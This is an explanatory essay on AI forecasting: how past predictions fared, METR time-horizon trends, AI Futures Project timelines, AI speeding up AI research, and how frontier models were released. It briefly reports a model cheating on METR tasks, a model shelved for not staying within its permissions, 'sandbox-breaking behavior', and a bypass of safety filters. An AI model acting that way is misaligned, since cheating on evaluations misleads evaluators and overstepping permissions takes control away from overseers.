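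Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of early gains as small because they were small in percentage points. A score of 2% reaches 32% in two years if it doubles every six months, but only 10% if it gains two points every six months. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts have been more accurate since. However, the 18 months he scored fall entirely within the faster trend, so forecasters who expected a slowdown score badly, and the results can't show whether one is still to come.

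Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million award. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd, who had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, thinks the solution is probably right, but full validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted rapid progress of this kind, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

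### Claims that ran ahead of events

Company leaders' most quotable predictions have a much worse record. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of published forecasts, rates the first mostly false and the second false. Fourteen months after Amodei's prediction, his company, Anthropic, reported that AI was writing over 80% of its code, and Anthropic is likely to use AI for programming more than most companies because it makes a programming tool.

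Todd found leaders only slightly too optimistic overall, and advises reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. By the same rule, a leader's 2026 forecast that AGI was two years away would mean 2028 to 2032. But Todd derived the rule from short forecasts, and it may not work for a system that nobody has begun to train.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known predictions. Of the five it has settled, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The misses include Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is good evidence against Hinton's advice on training, but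 it doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do.

One success in five is weak evidence about leaders in general, because the ledger is deliberately limited to the loudest claims, and people who expect nothing remarkable next year rarely make news by saying so. Sceptics can also make accurate short-range predictions, as Marcus did when he forecast that no single system would solve more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

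*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has been more accurate than most forecasts. In it, AI systems take over AI research and then improve very quickly. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, according to Todd, who links to the project's own updates. At that pace, something the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It gave the largest AI company annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

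The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so a somewhat slower pace is consistent with their views. In early 2026 one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The scenario's most dramatic events are set in the future and depend on AI accelerating its own development, and the pace of the first 18 months gives little evidence about whether that will happen.

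Predictions of economic upheaval have been the least accurate. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who expected AI to improve very fast were clearly right, which makes the lack of visible growth or job losses more puzzling. Most forecasters, including Todd, had not expected large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI companies' revenue can multiply without such effects because it started from almost nothing. Even $100 billion a year is well under 1% of the American economy.

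### From test scores to AGI dates

A person can forecast test scores well without knowing when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted higher scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The year's results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's date. Epoch AI notes that some people with late dates also expect rapid gains on benchmarks but doubt that those gains bring HLMI much closer.

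They have some grounds for doubt. RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback, while researchers at AI companies work with millions of lines of code and run many experiments at once. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He finds that the tasks models complete in real research are much shorter than *AI 2027* or extrapolated benchmark trends imply, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026.

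Mathematics is the best evidence on the other side. Todd had expected models to take longer to get from solving hard problems with known answers to having new insights, but they appear to have done it within months. However, a proof can be checked line by line, without waiting to see how customers or patients respond, and few occupations have a comparable way to check work.

The tournament's AGI forecasts have not yet been resolved. Rose Hadshar reports that in 2022 its superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. Five AI specialists gave 9% and 46%. The specialists have a better record on AI questions, but this is only a slight reason to lean towards their figures, because there were few specialists and those questions were closely related.

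Anyone who wants to move today's dates earlier to correct for past underestimation should first check whether the forecasters have already done so, to avoid correcting for the same error twice. Superforecasters seem to have adjusted already. The LEAP figures for 2026 imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, about twice the chance the tournament's superforecasters gave for 2050, although the people and the definitions differ.

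In a 2020 report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing AGI would need and arrived at a date in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews that report and finds her premises impressively accurate but her date about 20 years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so the verdict on her date rests on current forecasts, which could also be wrong.

If a forecaster hasn't yet adjusted her AGI forecast, how much she should change it depends on how much of the remaining work the tests measure. Suppose she expects AGI in 24 years, and test scores have been rising 1.5 times as fast as she predicted. If the tests measure everything that matters, she should cut the wait to 16 years. If they measure half of it, and she was right about the pace of the other half, the wait is 12/1.5 + 12 = 20 years. If the other half, which might include reliability over months of work, takes 1.5 times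 as long as she expected, the wait grows to 8 + 18 = 26 years.

The record gives her good reason to expect higher test scores and some reason to bring her AGI date forward. The third case requires AI to do worse than expected at real work while doing better than expected on tests, and there is little sign of that yet outside Naam's data. But if she made a cut of a third, as in the first case, she would be assuming that the tests leave nothing out.

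## Measured trends and the models built on them

Forecasters who use measurements to predict when AGI will arrive mostly rely on the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate. METR introduced this measure in 2025 and defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Unlike a score on an ordinary test, which can't exceed 100%, a time horizon has no upper limit, so forecasters can extend the trend to tasks that would take a person a month or a year.

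### How METR measures a time horizon

METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security that a program can mark as passed or failed. It times skilled people doing them, and estimates the time for tasks that nobody has completed under test conditions. The original set had 170 tasks, lasting from two seconds to eight hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of the research. Each model then attempts the tasks several times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

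P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points put b at roughly 0.6. On the same curve, the model would complete 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours and 90% of tasks that take about 18 minutes. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model runs. Recent models can finish an eight-hour task in under two hours.

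In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate for each hour a task would take a person. If so, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is a tenth. The model evidently fails some tasks that take a person an hour but completes others that take more than a working day.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
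| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The values from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from January 2026, when METR (2026) adopted a larger task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. In March, METR corrected a modelling error, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

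The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the start date. METR's original estimate was about seven months, for models from 2019 to 2025. On the newer tasks, the doubling time is 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and Anthropic says roughly four months. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3, a four-month one by 8, and an 89-day one by 17.

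### Extending the line to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from a 16-hour horizon. At four months per doubling, a model would reach a one-month horizon in about 14 months, around May 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 24 months, until early 2028.

This is for a 50% success rate, and few employers would keep someone who failed at half their projects. At 80% success, METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview was only 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is 5.8 doublings short of a month of work.

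| Doubling time | To one month at 50% success | To one month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 40 months |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the four-month forecast from spring 2027 to early 2028. Requiring 95% or 99% would move it much later, but the fitted curve is least reliable at those extremes.

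The starting point is also uncertain, because the test has few tasks hard enough to measure the best models. METR's February 2026 progress report already described the new task set as nearly saturated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the set's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so estimates of horizons around that length depend heavily on those five. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

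When METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference between the lowest and highest is 18 months of progress.

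New, longer tasks could fix the ceiling, but they would be expensive, since METR would have to pay several people for a month each to time a single one. The tasks would still not be representative of other work, because a program has to be able to mark the result, which rules out most of what a manager, a nurse or a barrister does. Even in programming, the maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests, mostly because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Naam argues that automated marking selects for clear-cut tasks and so overstates what models can do in ordinary jobs. METR acknowledges the problem and has been working on better tests.

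A one-month horizon in 2027 or 2028 would therefore be a remarkable result in software but would still fall short of AGI under most definitions in use, including METR's own. The extrapolation gives some reason to think that AI could reach that level in software first, but very little information about how much later it would do so in other kinds of work.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a computer model to convert horizons into forecast dates. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would value more than all its software engineers. A forecaster enters the current horizon, its doubling time and the horizon an automated coder would need. The model also allows progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

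*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes how two of these inputs changed in April. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years of work, but Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut this to one year.

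Going from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to three working years, about 6,000 hours, takes 12.3 doublings. If the doubling time stays constant, that is 68 months at the old pace and 49 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one working year shortens the new-pace estimate by only another six months, to autumn 2029, which is still more than a year after Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median. The remaining gap has to come from the assumption that AI will speed up its own development, which no time-horizon measurement can confirm.

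The project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress in AI research done by AI, had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The scenario kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the delay came from assuming smaller speedups before coding is fully automated. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence.

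| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder. A company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, which would meet most definitions of AGI that exclude physical work.

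Much of the December 2025 delay came from changed assumptions, while the November 2026 move came mostly from one new report about Anthropic. When a careful group's median moves by years in each direction within 12 months, its latest date is uncertain by at least that much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the same evidence but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

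None of these milestones requires the developer to sell anything.

### Forecasts from computing power and from almost nothing

Before METR's measurements, the most influential model of this kind was *Biological Anchors*, the 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, arrived at a date in the 2050s. She compared the training of an AI to biological processes. One comparison, or anchor, multiplies a guess at the brain's computing rate, 10^15 operations per second, by the roughly 10^9 seconds in a person's first 30 years, which gives 10^24 operations. Another uses an estimate of all the computing done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra weighted several such anchors and projected when someone could afford the computing they implied.

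Developers had passed the lowest of these figures by 2023 without producing AGI, so it was too low. The highest is still far beyond what they can reach. Because the figures span 17 powers of ten, the forecast date depended largely on the weight given to each. According to Sarma and colleagues, models based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked in 2021 what someone should believe who knew almost nothing about the technology. His method, called semi-informative priors, treats each year since researchers founded the field in 1956 as an attempt that failed. If p is the chance one would have given to success in the first year, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is

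1 / (1/p + n)

Davidson preferred a first-year probability of success (p) of about 1/300, based on how often other ambitious research goals succeed. After 70 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or 0.27%. Each further failure lowers that chance slightly, so the chance of success within the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

Starting from 1/100 instead would give 5.6% over those ten years, and 1/1,000 would give 0.9%. Counting from 2012, when neural networks became the field's main approach, makes hardly any difference if p is 1/300, because 14 and 70 failures are both small next to 300.

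The definition of an attempt makes a bigger difference. Far more people work on AI now than in 1970, so each year now contains many more chances to succeed. Davidson therefore also counted an attempt each time the total research effort so far grew by 1%. If that total grows 10% a year, almost ten attempts fit into each year. With 1/300 still used for each attempt, the chance over the next ten years rises to 9%. He did the same with the computing used in the largest training runs, which has grown even faster. His central estimate, which took such versions into account, was about 8% by 2036.

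Much of the rise comes from applying the same 1/300 to a smaller step, so these numbers depend heavily on a choice that nobody can check. They are still useful as a starting point. To get from 2.6% to a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. A forecaster who starts from 9% needs evidence only ten times as likely. Models that can do a day's programming are much more likely to exist if AGI is near, but they could also exist if the remaining problems take 30 years to solve. A factor of ten seems reasonable for this evidence and 37 seems harder to defend, though that is also a judgement.

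### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Every extrapolation so far has assumed that people continue to do most of the research. If AI does more of it, the doubling times could shrink. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and engineering its Claude models lead. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in more than 90% of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or had a larger role, but that it was not fully autonomous in any of the work.

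A large share of the work need not mean a large gain in speed, because the remaining steps hold everything up. If a fraction f of a project goes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would only double her speed. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, applies similar reasoning to how much code Anthropic produces. The same reasoning also explains why companies keep automating. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for human input, so removing the waiting could make a session up to five times as fast.

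The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and three colleagues. METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed employees and saw test results for models Anthropic had not released. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

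This report led the AI Futures Project to change its dates. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. On this measure, that is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although events had been behind the scenario on most others. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo had given such a fast acceleration only about a 4% chance.

METR's estimate is much less certain than the reaction to it suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.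 If the true acceleration were 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, AI would have contributed a factor of about 1.3. That would not be surprising, since the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Judging by public models alone, Anthropic's progress could have jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The evidence for a lasting acceleration comes from models that only Anthropic and METR have tested. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

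Readers can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing what drives the speedup would give competitors a roadmap. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but this adds little independent support because he works for the company under review.

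Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's overall progress had at most tripled. METR gave the polls very little weight. In May, its review of Anthropic's February risk report had similarly found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research (METR, 2026).

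Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted METR's findings at first but later had doubts. He thinks computing power for experiments, as distinct from training the final model, probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, part of what looks like AI's contribution would depend on buying more chips. He also points out that METR studied only AI research. An AI could become an excellent AI researcher and still lack the data to learn medicine or management. People who expect AGI to take decades often expect the delay to come from learning such fields, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

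Naam's finding that models complete only much shorter tasks in real research comes from data on OpenAI and Google. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company had not published comparable detail. His findings and METR's can both be true, because a model that needs help every hour can still save a researcher a lot of time, and most of the acceleration METR found came from AI used as an assistant. But an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027* requires AI that works without that help, and Naam's data are evidence against expecting such AI soon.

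### What would make progress feed on itself

Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the effective size of the research workforce. New ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

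If r is 2 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and progress accelerates until something else stops it. If r is 0.5, the next two doublings take 24 and 48 months, and progress keeps slowing even though no human is holding it back. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes 12 months.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate a model of this process and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes their argument and a reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went very quickly from useless to extraordinary by working with huge persistence on problems that people had left unfinished. A good supply of easy, neglected improvements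 would raise r, but only until AI had used them up.

The calculation also leaves out the expensive computers that AI researchers need to test their ideas. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people, but a hundredth of the computing power of today's companies, would probably make less progress than they do. If that is right, millions of automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

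### Power, chips, money and data

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electric power and the supply of advanced chips were the tightest limits. Data and delays in moving information between chips would become limits at larger scales. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, which amounts to a 10,000-fold increase in between six and seven years. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so that pace could continue until about 2030, when the largest run might cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

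Ord expects appreciable slowing sooner, from 2027 onwards, partly because developers can increase some inputs quickly only once. Many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training budget in two years, while the whole budget grows fourfold each year, the amount of reinforcement learning grows 800-fold. Over the next two years it can grow at most 32-fold, even if the developer spends the whole budget on it.

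This is a good reason to distrust the 89-day doubling time, which comes from the years when developers were making that shift. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of important bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. But METR had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view had changed several times during the review. According to Zvi, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the published version.

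A lack of data may limit AI more in other fields than in software. A developer can generate millions of programming problems and check the answers automatically. Judging a treatment plan or a hiring decision requires waiting for real-world results, and faster computers don't shorten that wait.

Money has not been a limit so far. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing, which helps produce better models and more revenue.

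But this growth can't continue for long without changing the whole economy. At the 2025 growth rate, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which passed $100 billion a year in July 2026, would reach $2.2 trillion by July 2028 and over $10 trillion by July 2029, about a third of the present American economy. Customers would pay that much only if AI were already doing a large part of their work. If it isn't, revenue growth will slow before the end of the decade, and growth in computing will slow with it. A forecaster who expects AGI to come from scaling should then give it a higher chance per year before about 2030 than in the years just after.

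## How the most capable models have been released so far

Past releases are the best direct evidence on whether the public would be able to use AGI, because they show what developers did with the most capable systems they had. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were each selling a recent flagship model to anyone who would pay. All three limited some computer-security abilities to customers they had vetted.

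The table lists the main cases. The wait is the time from a model's first public mention to the day ordinary customers could use it or another model of the same class.

| Model | First public word | First outside users | Ordinary customers | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Anyone, but only a small version | Full weights in November 2019 | 9 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Paying subscribers | Same day | None |
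| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Chosen organisations | Fable 5, of the same class, in June 2026, with some abilities blocked | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | August 2026 | Chosen organisations | Paid plans from 4 September, with some abilities blocked | 4 weeks |
| Unnamed mathematics model (OpenAI) | September 2026 | None known | No access by mid-October | Unfinished |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | None known | OpenAI shelved the release | No release |
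| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | End of September 2026 | Testers, partners and government users | Paid plans from 13 October | 2 weeks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | Paid plans | Same day, with some abilities blocked | None |

### From GPT-2 to Claude Fable

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text in bulk. It then published larger versions in stages. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model's weights.

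OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-4. According to the company's system card, a report on the model's risks, training ended in August 2022. OpenAI spent the next seven months testing and adjusting the model, and paying ChatGPT subscribers got it on 14 March 2023, the day it was announced. Microsoft revealed the same day that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, so some of the public had already used the model before OpenAI announced it.

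Anthropic was much more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving access only to a consortium of technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Anthropic wanted the consortium to strengthen existing code against such attacks. Anthropic also published a 244-page report on the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In a statement quoted by the software vendor WaveSpeedAI, Anthropic said it had no plans to open the Preview to everyone but eventually wanted its users to have models of that class.

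In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. They are the same model, but Fable has safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that without these safeguards people could use Fable to cause serious damage, according to Geo News' *Anthropic releases Mythos AI disguised as 'Claude Fable 5' for everyone* (2026).

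The public lost access to Fable 5 again within days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide with an additional filter, because researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the original safeguards. Mythos 5 came back for a set of government-approved US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

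If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, Americans could presumably have kept access to Fable 5 while everyone else lost it. Developers now vet more of their customers, so a similar order in the future might cut off only some customers.

### Different versions for different customers

Anthropic still releases its model in two versions. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 to all users and let organisations in security or biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's filters block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing attack code and most biology research. Blocked security requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and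 less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1. Security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories account for all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of version 5.1's were in security (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the filters now block fewer harmless requests. Outsiders can't tell how often a typical programmer is blocked without knowing the total number of requests.

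For security requests that the filters block, the gap between the public and vetted customers has grown with each version, even though the filters catch fewer requests. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 in June, when it was Anthropic's next-best model, and still went there in November, after approved organisations had received Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Some business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for weaknesses, but this doesn't give them the model for other work.

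OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to users on paid ChatGPT plans and outside developers within days. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month began to get it the next day.

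Astra was the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities. OpenAI therefore built the public version to refuse advanced security tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, adds that OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists gradually wider access through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI had announced nothing for users of the free plan.

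Google first limited Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of testers, trusted partners and government users. On 13 October, two weeks later, it opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced this under a page title that called the model "available for everyone", but free users still couldn't use it, as Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported. Vetted security specialists get a version with extra abilities through Google's Fairwind programme, which the company planned to open to hundreds of new participants, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

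Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Argon's introductory price was $2 per million tokens a customer sends and $10 per million the model produces, and Google planned to double both on 30 November. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50 when it came out. Fable 5 cost the same in June, but Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40, so customers who could afford the best models in June can now do somewhat more with the same money.

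### Models that stayed inside

Developers have also withheld whole models. In late September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

OpenAI released a successor seven weeks later. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model, alongside a cheaper model called Sol. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that both came out on 17 November and that subscribers to four kinds of paid plan could use them that day. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. None of its earlier public models had reached that level. InfoCity's *OpenAI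 представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company responded by increasing monitoring and tightening its filters.

It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a corrected version of 6.1 or a separate model, so it's also unclear exactly how long the cancellation kept 6.1's abilities from the public. Google also said in September that it no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, and it was selling Argon by mid-October. With this many competitors, a cancellation may delay the public's access to a model's abilities by only weeks.

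The public may have to wait longer for the OpenAI model that produced the claimed Navier–Stokes solution. In September OpenAI also said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts selected from the model's work on about 4,000 problems. It did not disclose the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

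OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a version that a computer can check, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The company said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

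Mathematicians can read these proofs and build on them, but they can't give the model a problem of their own. If a company likewise sold only what its AGI produced, people might benefit a great deal, but the company would decide which problems the AGI worked on.

### Whether the wait is growing

In the 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project), Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier ability first exists and when the public hears of it. The waits in the table start when the public first hears of a model, so the full release gap is the sum of the two periods.

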